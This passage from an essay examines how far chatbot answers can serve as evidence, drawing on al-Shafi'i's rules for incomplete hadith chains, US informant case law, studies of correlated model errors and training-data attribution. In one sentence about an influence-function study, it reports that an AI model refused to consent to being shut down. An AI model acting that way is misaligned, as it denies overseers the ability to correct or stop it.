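None of these is conclusive. Al-Shāfiʿī notes that a second incomplete report could also come from someone unacceptable. The Successor may have heard the Companion's opinion and assumed that it went back to the Prophet, in which case the opinion would be the origin of the report and not support for it. IslamWeb's *The Conditions for Accepting a Mursal Hadith According to Imam As-Shafi‘i* (2026), a religious ruling, explains that the scholars' agreement usually indicates that they relied on some real basis. But they might equally have relied on the mursal report itself, and then their agreement would add nothing.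 Even when a report meets the conditions, al-Shāfiʿī says only that he prefers to accept it, and he gives it less authority than a report with a full chain.

He refused the mursal reports of later narrators altogether. He had known scholars who were so eager to learn that they took reports from people they should have avoided. Some would accept a source they knew to be weak if it agreed with them and reject a trustworthy one if it didn't.

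For al-Shāfiʿī, a narrator's honesty could not make up for a missing source. Muḥammad ibn al-Munkadir related that a man complained to the Prophet that his father wanted to take his property, and that the Prophet answered, "You and your property belong to your father." Al-Shāfiʿī considered Ibn al-Munkadir entirely trustworthy, but rejected the report because "we do not know from whom he accepted" it. He also knew of no jurist who followed it, and thought it fitted badly with the rules of inheritance, which treat a son's property as his own.

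Scholars still argue about whether al-Shāfiʿī made an exception for Saʿīd ibn al-Musayyab, a leading Successor in Medina. Al-Shāfiʿī cited Saʿīd's mursal report that the Prophet forbade people to sell meat for live animals, and remarked that Saʿīd's mursal reports were good. In the eleventh century al-Juwaynī took this to mean that al-Shāfiʿī accepted them outright, because people had traced them and found complete chains. His contemporary al-Khaṭīb al-Baghdādī answered that some of them had no sound chain. Mohd Hussain and colleagues side with al-Khaṭīb. The meat report supports their view, because al-Shāfiʿī also cited a story in which Abū Bakr, a Companion and the first caliph, refused to let a man exchange a young goat for part of a slaughtered camel.

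Al-Māwardī offered another explanation, that al-Shāfiʿī accepted Saʿīd's reports on their own early in his career but later changed his mind. Attorah (2022), in *The Shāfa’ī Doctrine of Ḥadīth-e-Mursal*, lists five conditions for accepting mursal reports from the senior Successors, but also quotes Ibn Burhān's view that the school accepts only the mursal reports of Companions and of Saʿīd. Schacht found that al-Shāfiʿī sometimes used a mursal report without other support, so he may not always have followed his own rules.

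### Honest informants and good information

American police often learn about crimes from people they can't or won't name. They normally need a warrant to search a house, and the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution requires "probable cause" for one. An officer swears a written statement, and a magistrate who has never met the informant decides whether it shows probable cause.

The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), which reconsidered a test from two earlier cases. In one of them, *Aguilar v. Texas* (1964), officers swore that they had received "reliable information from a credible person" about heroin in a house, much as al-Shāfiʿī introduced his unnamed source. The Court held that this was not enough for a warrant. Otherwise, a policeman who could not get a warrant on his own mere suspicion could tell it to a colleague, who could then swear that he had it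 from a credible person.

After *Aguilar* and *Spinelli v. United States* (1969), many courts required the police to show separately how an informant knew what he reported (his "basis of knowledge") and why he should be thought honest or his information reliable (his "veracity"). An informant could meet the first requirement by stating that he had seen the drugs himself, and the police could meet the second by pointing to accurate tips he had given before. *Spinelli* added that a very detailed tip might show that the informant had more to go on than a rumour. The tip in that case, that William Spinelli was running an illegal gambling operation with two telephones, was not detailed enough.

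Whether an informant is honest is a separate question from how he knows what he reports, because an honest man may repeat gossip and a liar may have witnessed the event. A Maryland court would not accept a bare conclusion even from an informant with credibility "amounting to sainthood". Al-Shāfiʿī treated Ibn al-Munkadir in much the same way.

### The letter about Lance and Sue Gates

On 3 May 1978 the police in Bloomingdale, a suburb of Chicago, received an anonymous handwritten letter. The writer claimed that Lance and Sue Gates lived entirely by selling drugs and had more than $100,000 worth in their basement. According to the letter, Sue would drive to Florida that day, leave the car for someone to load with drugs, and fly home. Lance would fly down a few days later to drive the car back. The writer did not explain how he or she knew any of this.

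A detective found the couple's address and learned that an "L. Gates" had booked a flight to West Palm Beach for 5 May. Federal agents watched him arrive and take a taxi to a Holiday Inn, where he went to a room registered to Susan Gates. At seven the next morning he left with a woman in a Mercury and drove north on a highway that leads towards Chicago. The Mercury's number plate was registered to another car he owned. The detective presented this evidence to a judge, who issued a warrant for the house and the car. The police were waiting when the couple got home, about 22 hours after leaving Florida, and found about 350 pounds of marijuana in the boot and more drugs in the house.

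The Illinois courts excluded the evidence because the letter failed both parts of the test. The Supreme Court agreed that the letter alone would not have justified a search, since it gave no reason to think its writer was honest or well informed. But a majority abandoned the two-part test and told magistrates to decide from all the circumstances together whether there was a "fair probability" of finding evidence. Strength on one part could now make up for weakness on the other, as could some other sign of reliability. In the majority's view, if an informant was known for unusually reliable predictions of certain crimes in a locality, his failure to explain how he knew should not automatically rule out a search.

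In this case the detective's work supplied the offsetting strength. Travel plans are hard to predict, so whoever knew the couple's had probably heard them from the couple or someone close to them, and might well know about the drugs too. The majority admitted that a travel agent or a talkative neighbour could also have known the plans, but thought the probability high enough for a search.

Justice White agreed that the warrant was valid but wanted to keep the old test, which he thought the confirmed predictions satisfied. He argued that if a good record could replace an account of how the informant knew, a respected police officer's bare word should be enough for a warrant, but the Court had always held that it wasn't.

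In dissent, Justice Brennan, joined by Justice Marshall, wanted assurance that an honest person had obtained the information in a reliable way, and thought this mattered even more when the informant was anonymous. He used an example from White's opinion in *Spinelli*. If an informant says there is gambling equipment in Apartment 607 and then describes Apartment 201 perfectly, being right about 201 hardly makes him more believable about 607. The majority quoted the same opinion for the opposite purpose, because White had also written that an informant who is right about some things "is more probably right about other facts".

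Justice Stevens, joined by Brennan, focused on a mistake in the letter. It said Sue would fly home, but she was in Florida and drove north with Lance. If the letter had been right, one of them would always have been in Bloomingdale, perhaps to guard something in the basement, but both were more than a thousand miles away. A wife meeting her husband in Florida and driving home with him was also much less odd than the trip the letter described. The majority replied that informants need not be infallible. That is fair, but it doesn't answer Stevens's point that the mistake made the rest less suspicious. Stevens also asked how the evidence taken together could be enough when the Illinois courts had found neither veracity nor a basis of knowledge. He suspected that his colleagues were influenced by what the police later found.

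### Confirming the easy part

In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), an anonymous caller told Miami police that a young black man in a plaid shirt at a particular bus stop was carrying a gun. The police found a man there who fitted the description, searched him and found a gun. The search required only "reasonable suspicion", a lower standard than probable cause, but the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that the police didn't have it.

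The description was accurate, but anybody passing the bus stop could have given it. The caller made no prediction that the police could use to test his or her knowledge. The Supreme Court said that a tip must be reliable "in its assertion of illegality", not just in identifying a particular person. Describing the shirt correctly did not show that the caller knew about the gun, which was the part that mattered.

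In *Navarette v. California* (2014), the US Supreme Court upheld, by five votes to four, a traffic stop based on an anonymous call. A woman had called 911 to report that a pickup truck had just run her off the road, and gave its number plate. Eighteen minutes later, the police found the truck about where they expected it, stopped it, and discovered thirty pounds of marijuana. The majority reasoned that she must have seen what she reported, that she had called almost at once, and that callers know the police can trace emergency calls and prosecute people who make false ones. Justice Scalia, dissenting, doubted that anonymous callers know this. He also noted that the police had followed the truck for about five minutes and seen nothing wrong with the driving.

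The woman who reported that a truck had run her off the road didn't need to explain how she knew, because she was describing her own experience. The caller in Miami who reported a gun might have seen it, heard about it from a friend or invented it.

### Which conditions a model could meet

In both traditions, a reputation for honesty is not enough. Al-Shāfiʿī accepted a mursal report only if the narrator chose his sources carefully and something outside the report supported it. The American rule since *Gates* is looser, but a detective still had to corroborate the letter in that case before it could justify a search. The standards differ partly because a tip only has to justify a search, which then shows whether the tip was right. Al-Shāfiʿī was deciding how people should pray, and he had no such check. Similarly, a chatbot's answer that the harbour master was born on 3 May 1824 may be reason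 enough to visit the parish office, but not to order a plaque.

A model could acquire a record like that of the informant in *Gates* whose predictions were unusually reliable, if someone checked enough of its answers. The Court was careful to limit that example to certain crimes in one locality. The visitor would similarly need a record for something like the birth dates of minor Victorian officials. (How much such a record proves is partly a matter of statistics.)

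The visitor can also look for outside support, but she has to avoid the mistake the police made in Miami. If the chatbot correctly names the river and describes the harbour, she learns only that its training text covered the port, perhaps in a few guidebooks. A better sign would be an obscure detail from the same document as the date. Suppose the chatbot also names the curate who baptised the child, and a clergy list in another archive shows that he served the parish in 1824. She would then have some reason, though not a strong one, to think that the training text included the parish register or a copy of it. The model might instead have picked up the curate's name elsewhere and guessed the date.

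Unconfirmed details are much weaker evidence when they come from a model than from a person. *Spinelli* allowed a magistrate to treat a detailed tip as a sign that the informant had good access to the facts, because people who repeat a rumour usually don't know the details. That inference fails for a model, as the cold bacon example showed.

Al-Shāfiʿī's rule about differences between narrators is more useful here. The visitor could ask the chatbot about other officials covered in a good local history and compare its answers with the book. Al-Shāfiʿī would approve if the chatbot gave the right year but no day, but if it added a middle name missing from the book, she would have a reason to doubt it.

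His requirement that a narrator name good sources is the hardest to apply to an AI. The people Ibn Shihāb named were a sample of those he learned from, so a critic could infer something about the people he left out. A model's references are not a sample of its training text. A model that always cites parish registers and university presses may only have learned which references look respectable. If it can search the web, the pages it picks show how well it searches rather than what it absorbed in training. The duty to choose good sources really falls on the developer, who decides which text to train on. Developers do filter that text, but they also want an enormous amount of it, like the scholars who were so eager to learn that they took reports from almost anyone. Outsiders seldom know enough about the filtering to judge it. They can ask the model for its missing source, as Maʿmar asked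 who the missing person was, but they can't rely on the answer.

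## Does agreement among AI systems count as corroboration?

The visitor's chatbot can't name its source for the date, so she asks two others. Both also give the deputy harbour master's date of birth as 3 May 1824. If three people in the port had told her this, she would consider it well confirmed, provided they hadn't discussed it with one another.

Langlois and Seignobos thought that a single statement never proves a fact, but that several agreeing ones can. Observers' mistakes tend to differ, so observers who agree have probably all seen the same thing. But if a hundred authors reproduce one observation, the historian still has only one observation. Several newspapers may print the same correspondent's letter, or several reporters may rely on one colleague's account. Langlois and Seignobos therefore tell historians to show that statements are independent before counting them as such.

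Two reports are independent if neither derives from the other or from a shared origin, and if no shared influence makes them err alike. Magnus (2009), in *On Trusting Wikipedia*, calls comparing several sources "sampling" and gives the example of a patient who asks for a second opinion. A second opinion protects her against one doctor's careless mistake. But if both doctors rely on the same test, and the test gives false positives, the second will agree with the first even if the two have never met.

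### The arithmetic of witnesses

Suppose a witness affirms a true claim with probability 0.8 and a false one with probability 0.2, and the hearer starts with even odds. Hearing the witness affirm the claim multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2, or 4, which makes them 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. If three independent witnesses affirm it, the odds are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, or 98.5%. If the second and third repeat whatever the first says, they would have done so whether the claim was true or false, so the probability stays at 80%.

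Usually the hearer doesn't know which case she is in. Say there is a half chance that all three are independent and a half chance that two are copying the first. The probability that all three affirm the claim is then

$$0.5\times0.8^3+0.5\times0.8=0.656$$

if it is true, and

$$0.5\times0.2^3+0.5\times0.2=0.104$$

if it is false. The odds are 6.3 to 1, or about 86%, so the possibility of copying removes most of what the extra witnesses would have added.

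More witnesses don't solve the problem. If ten affirm the claim under the same assumptions, the probability is only 82%, lower than with three. Ten independent witnesses of this quality would seldom all agree, even about something true, so their unanimity makes it about 90% likely that they are copying. If nine affirmed the claim and the tenth denied it, they could not all be copying the same person, and the odds would be 65,536 to 1. (Nobody should take that figure literally, because in real life nine people may copy one another while the tenth goes his own way.)

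Langlois and Seignobos call it a paradox that agreement can prove more when it covers only a few points. Two people who watch the same event notice different things, so if their accounts give the same details in the same order, both probably come from a single account. Historians therefore look for accounts that differ in most respects but agree on a few points. For the visitor, a sailor's letter complaining about the noise at the deputy harbour master's birthday party in early May would be better evidence than a third chatbot giving the same date.

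### Asking the same model again

One of Langlois and Seignobos's examples of false independence is an author who records the same observation in several documents. Repeated answers from one chatbot aren't independent either. Models normally pick each word partly at random from the likely ones, so the answers can vary, and developers often sample many answers and take the most common. With enough samples, this will be the answer the model is most likely to produce. This method removes occasional slips, but if the model's usual answer is 3 May and the man was born on 8 May, a hundred samples will probably yield the wrong date and make it look better established.

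Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 people on a graduate computing course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. Each participant put every assigned question to a model 50 times. On graduate-level science questions with four options, in about three-quarters of cases the largest model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time. Of those highly consistent answers, 48% were wrong. A smaller model in the family was less consistent but about as accurate. Across the experiment, agreement and correctness were positively but weakly correlated. These are old models, so the error rate is weak evidence about current ones, but it shows that a model can be highly consistent and still often be wrong.

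Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested whether voting makes models more truthful when nothing outside them can check the answer. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, they took 25 samples per question from each of five open models and tried five ways of combining them, including a majority vote and a vote weighted by confidence. The questions covered general facts, common sense, expert knowledge and events after the models' training. None of the methods consistently improved accuracy, though they used 25 times as much computation as a single answer. On the factual questions, a majority vote took one model from 74% to 80% and left another at 61%. That set had only 100 questions, so the six-point gain could be chance.

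Some mistakes are so stable that resampling never exposes them. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call a wrong answer a self-consistent error if the model repeats it, in the same or equivalent words, in all 15 further samples. They counted such errors in nine models from the Qwen and Llama families on trivia and school science questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, and sometimes slightly more. So as models improve, self-consistent errors may make up a larger share of the mistakes that remain.

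Tan and colleagues also tested a method that flags an answer as doubtful if the samples differ in meaning. Given one right and one wrong science answer from a small Llama model, it ranked the wrong one as more doubtful 88% of the time when the model's errors varied between samples. For self-consistent errors the figure was 46%, slightly worse than chance. The visitor should still ask her chatbot again in a fresh conversation, because a different date would be a useful warning. Getting the same date is much weaker evidence that it is right.

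### Asking a different model

In his later paper on chatbots, Magnus extends his worry about sampling, which he first raised about doctors, to machines. He thinks that someone who consults several chatbots, or one chatbot several times, is little better off than someone who asks once. He adds that if she also consults traditional sources, it is unclear why she needs the chatbot. One answer is that it may help her find those sources, for example by telling her which parish to write to. Whether a second chatbot adds anything depends on how often the two make the same mistakes.

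Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistakes, using data on over 350 models. Their data included two public leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on multiple-choice questions. They compared models in pairs and counted only the questions both got wrong, because two good models will agree on many right answers. On a leaderboard with 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On another, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

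Kim and colleagues found that models from the same developer, or built on the same underlying design, made more similar errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers controlled for developer and design. Models from different companies don't necessarily err independently either. Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to more than 99.8% of the questions both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no published link between them.

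Multiple-choice questions may exaggerate how often models make the same mistakes, because a tempting wrong option leads many of them to the same answer. Some of the shared "errors" could also be mistakes in the answer key, in which case accurate models would agree because they were right. Still, tests of newer models also show shared errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

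Models also fail together on questions that aren't multiple-choice. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model based on how often pairs failed together predicted only about 2%. Chen also proves that figures for pairs can't determine how often a whole group fails. The result shows that a large and varied group of models can all fail on the same problems, but not how often they would mislead someone by agreeing, because they may have given different wrong answers.

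A standard formula converts correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones. If $n$ judges have an average correlation of $r$ between their errors, they are worth

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 among nine AI judges, which makes them worth about 2.2 votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independence would predict fewer than one. If more judges joined with the same average correlation, the total could never exceed 1/0.39, or about 2.6, however many there were.

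One might hope to get round this by choosing models from different families. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, begin with the probability that two models both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, it is

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Two independent models with error rates of 10% and 5% would both accept 0.5% of false claims. If the weaker model shared all of the better model's errors, both would accept 5%. With a correlation of 0.3 between their errors, both would accept about 2.5%, five times the rate for independent models.

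Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models, partly with simple classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activity. With one kind of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between them from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, that share was slightly higher for pairs from different families than for pairs from the same family. Individual models' error rates varied so much that they mattered more than the choice of family.

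More encouragingly, Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, a much larger Llama model consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. This doesn't contradict the 60% that Kim and colleagues found, because their figure excludes every question the second model got right, and those are the questions on which a second opinion helps.

For someone who already has one model's answer, a second model's agreement multiplies the odds by

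$$\frac{P(\text{second model agrees}\mid\text{first is right})}{P(\text{second model agrees}\mid\text{first is wrong})}.$$

Suppose the first model's answer is 80% likely to be right, and the second model would repeat a right answer 80% of the time. If it would repeat only 10% of the first model's errors, its agreement raises the probability to 97%. If it would repeat 60% of them, the probability rises only to 84%. So Magnus is too pessimistic about models that often fail on different questions. But the visitor doesn't know how often her chatbots repeat each other's errors about minor Victorian officials.

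### What the three chatbots have in common

Models may make the same mistakes because developers train them in similar ways and on much of the same text. To look for similarities that had nothing to do with knowledge, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues gave models 10,000 strings of random characters and made them choose A, B, C or D for each. There was no right answer, yet the correlation between some models' choices was as high as 0.35. Two models can therefore agree just because they have the same guessing habits.

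This matters most for the unrecorded breakfast. If three chatbots all answer bread, cold bacon and tea, they may only be making the same guess, so their agreement adds no evidence.

The date is different because there are thousands of possible days, so models that were guessing would be less likely to pick the same one. (They might still favour certain dates, as people favour certain numbers when asked for a random one.) If all three chatbots give 3 May 1824, this suggests that some text contains that date. But it may be the same text in each case. If the local historian misread the parish register, three models trained on his book could all repeat his mistake.

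Even three models with separate training texts would not give her three observations of the birth. Langlois and Seignobos point out that if only one person could have observed or reported a fact, every account of it goes back to that person. Here every account probably goes back to the curate's entry. If separate copies agreed, she could be more confident that nobody had miscopied the entry, but not that the curate wrote down the right day.

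### What disagreement can still reveal

AI models disagree fairly often, which they would hardly ever do if they were simply copies of one another. Lenz's *Beyond Benchmarks*, a study by a fact-checking company, tested five leading systems, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 1,000 claims that the company's users had recently submitted. All five could search the web, and each had to rate every claim as True, Mostly True, Mixed, Mostly False or False. In the ratings, captured in July 2026, the systems were not unanimous on 63% of the 997 claims that had five usable ratings.

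That headline figure overstates the conflict. On 40% of the claims, the ratings were only one step apart, such as True and Mostly True, which may be a difference over what the labels mean. The ratings were two or more steps apart on 23%, and on 3% one system rated the claim True while another rated it False. Lenz also has a commercial interest in showing that people shouldn't rely on a single chatbot, but it published the ratings for each claim, so others can check its counts.

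The study had no answer key, so it can't show how often the systems were right or how often all five were wrong together. Models that often disagree can still share many errors, since they may disagree on some claims and make the same mistake on others. The systems may also have disagreed partly because they found different web pages.

Unlike agreement, disagreement between chatbots can prove an error even when nobody knows the right answer. If one chatbot gives 3 May and another gives 4 June, at least one must be wrong. The visitor then knows to look further before she orders a plaque, a warning she wouldn't have had if she had asked only one. She still doesn't know which date to reject, and going with the majority may not help. For 98.4% of the questions in the Colombian law test, at least one of the fifteen models gave the right answer, but voting often failed to select it.

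Agreement also varies by subject. In the Lenz study, the ratings were two or more steps apart on 30% of health claims but only 13% of history claims. People argue less about a fact when there is only one account of it, as Langlois and Seignobos complained in the case of Herodotus and the Medes, so the closer ratings on history don't show that the systems know it better.

Gorbett and colleagues describe a way to find some shared errors even when two models agree. They ask each model separately about a claim and its opposite, such as whether sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and whether it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error, and nobody needs to know the right answer to detect it. The visitor could ask each chatbot, in separate conversations, whether the deputy harbour master was born before midsummer 1824 and whether he was born after it. If both chatbots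 said yes to both questions, their agreement would be worthless as evidence. But a model that consistently gives the wrong date will pass this test. Gorbett and colleagues warn that the test therefore finds the fewest shared errors in models that seldom contradict themselves, however many errors they actually share.

### When AI text comes back as evidence

Suppose a chatbot invented the date, and the visitor passed it to the town council, which put it on its website. A genealogy site copied it, and a travel writer copied it from the genealogy site. A year later, somebody asks another chatbot when the man was born. It searches the web, finds all three pages, and answers 3 May 1824, citing three sources. The pages appear to be separate evidence for the date, but all of them repeat the first chatbot's guess. This is known as circular confirmation.

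None of these pages makes 3 May more likely to be correct. The council was repeating what the visitor said, so it would have published that date even if it were wrong, and the other two would still have copied it. This can happen without anyone being dishonest or even especially careless, since each of them may have checked the date against a page that looked independent.

Wikipedia caused a milder version of this problem. In his 2009 paper, Magnus notes that many websites copy its text without saying so. Don Fallis had replied that readers can easily recognise a word-for-word copy and discount it. Magnus answers that Wikipedia changes, so a page copied a year ago may no longer look like the current article, though it still makes many of the same claims. People also add claims from well-known sources to Wikipedia and repeat Wikipedia's claims on their own pages. Readers who compare websites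 can therefore easily overcount the support for a claim that has been in Wikipedia for a long time.

AI text makes the copying harder to see. Historians detect a common origin partly from the same details appearing in the same order, but a chatbot can rewrite one paragraph in ten ways with no phrase in common. If developers later train a model on the council's page and its copies, the model may give the date without searching.

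The Lenz study accidentally recorded a small case of this circularity. The company didn't want the systems to look up its own published verdicts, so it set four of the five search tools to exclude its website. Google's tool had no such setting in the version Lenz used. The site still appeared among the sources in 39 of 5,000 runs, and 10 of those runs cited Lenz's verdict on the very claim being tested. That is a tiny share, but it would not include citations of pages elsewhere that repeated Lenz's verdicts.

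The visitor can avoid this circularity by looking for a source older than the chatbots. A history of the port printed in 1891 may have the date wrong, but it can't have taken it from an AI. A web page archived before chatbots existed would work too. If the earliest page she can find appeared after the council put the date on its website, she should count everything she has found as one source until she knows where the council got the date.

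## Can a model's sources be recovered from its training data?

The chatbot can't tell the visitor which document it learned the deputy harbour master's date of birth from, but someone with access to its training text might be able to find out. Researchers call this training-data attribution. They can search the text for the words of the answer, or estimate how the answer would change if a document had been given more or less weight in training. They can also train a model to name a document whenever it states a fact.

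### Searching for the same words

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a search tool that the Allen Institute for AI built for its OLMo models. The institute publishes their training text, which for one model comes to 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool finds every stretch of a finished answer that also appears word for word in those documents.

The program can search the training text quickly because the institute has already sorted it. The index, called a suffix array, lists every position in the text in the alphabetical order of the words that follow. To look up part of an answer, the program finds where that part would belong in the list, and the longest match must be next to that place. The search takes about four and a half seconds for an answer of typical length.

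Most matches are stock phrases, so the tool filters them. It multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each match and keeps the matches with the smallest products, which tend to be long or to contain rare words. It then fetches up to ten documents for each and ranks them with BM25, a formula that scores a document by how many of the query's words it contains, with more weight for rare words. When OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, a user could open documents with the same words and often find the address of the original web page.

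Liu and colleagues warn that training documents found by matching an answer's wording are neither causes of the answer nor evidence for it. For example, the words "was born on 3 May 1824" might match a page about a Danish organist but would not match a parish register that writes "3d May".

Later tests show the same strengths and weaknesses. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) reports that a rebuilt version of the tool found the source of all 192 passages copied directly from training text. But in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), renaming the variables in code broke up the matches, and for longer pieces the true source no longer ranked first. *InfiniSearch* (2026) describes a way to search OLMo's training text without requiring identical wording. In a small comparison that ranked documents by relevance to the model's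 output, the best document from OLMoTrace ranked 84.5th on average.

### Estimating a document's influence

A training document that matches a model's answer may not have affected that answer. Retraining the model without the document would test this directly, but doing so for each of billions of documents would be too expensive. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) applied a statistical approximation that estimates the effect of removing training data from the finished model, without retraining it.

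Let $f(\theta)$ be the logarithm of the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to the answer "3 May 1824". The influence of a document $z$ on that answer is

$$\mathcal{I}_f(z)=-\nabla_\theta f(\theta^*)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta^*).$$

The parameters at the end of training are $\theta^*$, and the loss $L(z,\theta^*)$ measures how badly the model predicts the text of $z$. The gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ lists how the loss would change with a small change to each parameter, and $\nabla_\theta f$ does the same for the answer's log-probability, $f$. The formula has a minus sign because training moves the parameters against the gradient of the loss. The Hessian, $H$, describes how the average loss over all the training text curves as the parameters move. Multiplying by its inverse allows large movements in directions that would hardly disturb the model's other predictions,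 and only small ones in directions that would disturb them more. A positive $\mathcal{I}_f(z)$ means that more training on $z$ would make the answer more likely. With $N$ documents, one extra copy of $z$ changes $f$ by about $\mathcal{I}_f(z)/N$, and removing one copy changes it by about $-\mathcal{I}_f(z)/N$.

The difficulty is $H$, which has a row and a column for every parameter. For a model with 52 billion parameters, that makes about $2.7\times10^{21}$ entries. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, made the calculation affordable for a model of that size in several steps:

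1. They replaced $H$ with a related matrix and added a small constant along its diagonal, so that an inverse always exists.
2. They treated each layer of the network separately, and built each layer's part of the matrix from two much smaller ones. One summarises the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. They then corrected the scale of the result along its main directions.
3. They processed dozens of questions together, so that they had to compute each document's gradient only once, and they searched only a fraction of the training text.

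These shortcuts have drawbacks. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that influence functions predict the effect of real retraining poorly in neural networks, and that their own version instead estimates the effect of a small adjustment that keeps the model close to its current state. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) got poor results in most of their tests. They blame both the approximations and the definition of influence, because a change in a model's parameters need not produce a matching change in its behaviour.

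Grosse and colleagues found that influence was spread over many passages. In a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages mainly shared words with the output, while in the largest model they shared its theme. When an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down, the top passage for the largest model came from a novel in which a lonely computer called Hal pleads with the crew to stay. A passage had significant influence only if words related to the question came before words related to the answer. A register that gives the date before the name might therefore do little to help a model answer "When was he born?", though a person reading it would learn the date just as easily.

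### Training a model to name documents

Khalifa and colleagues used made-up biographies with identifiers to show that a model can be trained without losing the source. They also tested where to put the identifier. Placing it once at the beginning or end of a document worked badly, apparently because the model linked it to the whole document rather than to individual facts. Repeating it after every sentence worked much better. When the model gave a correct answer about a document that the citation training had not covered, its first choice of identifier was right 47.3% of the time if the identifiers were made from people's surnames, and 39.8% if they were random numbers. But repetition added about 80% to the training text and made the model worse at predicting ordinary prose.

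Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in *Cite Pretrain* on Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and a set of invented documents, using titles as identifiers. Adding the title to each document, which they call passive indexing, achieved very little. On questions about scientific papers, only 2.4% of the citations from a 7-billion-parameter model named the right paper. Repeating the documents more often taught the model to recognise them but didn't help it cite them. It named the title 75% of the time when given a whole invented document, but only 6% of the time when given a question and its own answer.

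Their alternative, active indexing, uses other models to write new training examples. Some name a document and ask what it contains, and others state facts from several documents and cite each one. These examples contained seven times as much text as the original collection. Training on them raised the share of correct citations to 32.6% for the scientific papers, and from 2.4% to 24.4% for the invented documents.

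A model might also guess a title from the subject of the question. Huang and colleagues tested this on a model trained only on the invented documents. About 40% of its citations were correct even when many other titles resembled the answer more closely than the right one, so the model was not only guessing. But guessing does explain some successes on a set of questions based on Wikipedia. There, 20% of the model's citations supported its claims without any indexing, partly because the title of a Wikipedia article is usually the name of its subject.

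Both groups restricted their models to identifiers that exist. This prevents invented references, but every wrong citation then names a real document. Even a correct citation doesn't show where the model learned the fact. If ten documents give the harbour master's date of birth, the model may cite one of them but have learned the date mostly from the other nine.

*DebugLM* (2026) extended the approach to several stages of training, with a model that produces a provenance tag with each response. The tests used examples held out from training, so they show that a model can recognise the kind of data an answer belongs to, but not that it can recall a particular document.

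### Influence is not evidence

The visitor would like the most influential document to state the date. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, checked how often it does. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 365 million passages from the web. For each of 5,415 facts, such as the country a college is in, they searched all the passages using two methods. BM25 compares words and ignores the model. TrackStar, their own version of influence functions, compresses each passage's gradient to 65,536 numbers.

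BM25 was much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact. It put at least one in its top ten for 84.5% of the facts, and TrackStar did so for 51.5%. The researchers also scored each search by the position of the first such passage, giving 1 for first place, ½ for second, ⅓ for third and so on. BM25 averaged 0.687 and TrackStar 0.338.

Influence was measured by giving the finished model one more training step on a retrieved passage and checking how much more likely the right answer became. On this measure the order was reversed, and TrackStar did better than BM25, with an average gain of 2.11% compared with 0.83%. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, even sentences known to state the fact had less effect than the ones TrackStar chose.

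Some of the influential passages make sense as grounds for a guess. The top passage for a Dutch poet's native language gave his birthplace as Amsterdam. The top passage for the city where Alemayehu Shumye died, Addis Ababa, was about a different man called Alemayehu. The equivalent for the harbour master might be a page about another port official born in the 1820s. Other passages were noise, such as a podcast page that ranked first for the city where Cadillac was founded.

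The extra training step may exaggerate the difference, because training a model again on a fact it can already state changes it little. Chang and colleagues also found that influential passages stated the fact more often as models grew and trained for longer. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that models depend more on individual documents for facts than for reasoning. But even in that study's models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, a document supporting the fact was among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases.

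Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, showed that part of the problem is how attribution is calculated. If a model gives probability $p$ to the next token of a document, the usual gradient contains a factor of $(1-p)$. Once the model has learned the date, $p$ may be 0.99 in the sentence that states it, and the factor shrinks that sentence's contribution to a hundredth. Averaging over the whole document reduces it further. They removed the factor and counted only the highest-scoring tokens. In tests on made-up facts taught to a small model, this increased the share of the right documents recovered by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

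That is a large improvement, but the facts were fictitious, so the model could only have learned them from the documents that stated them. The experiment can't measure how often a model answers real questions by drawing on documents that never state the answer.

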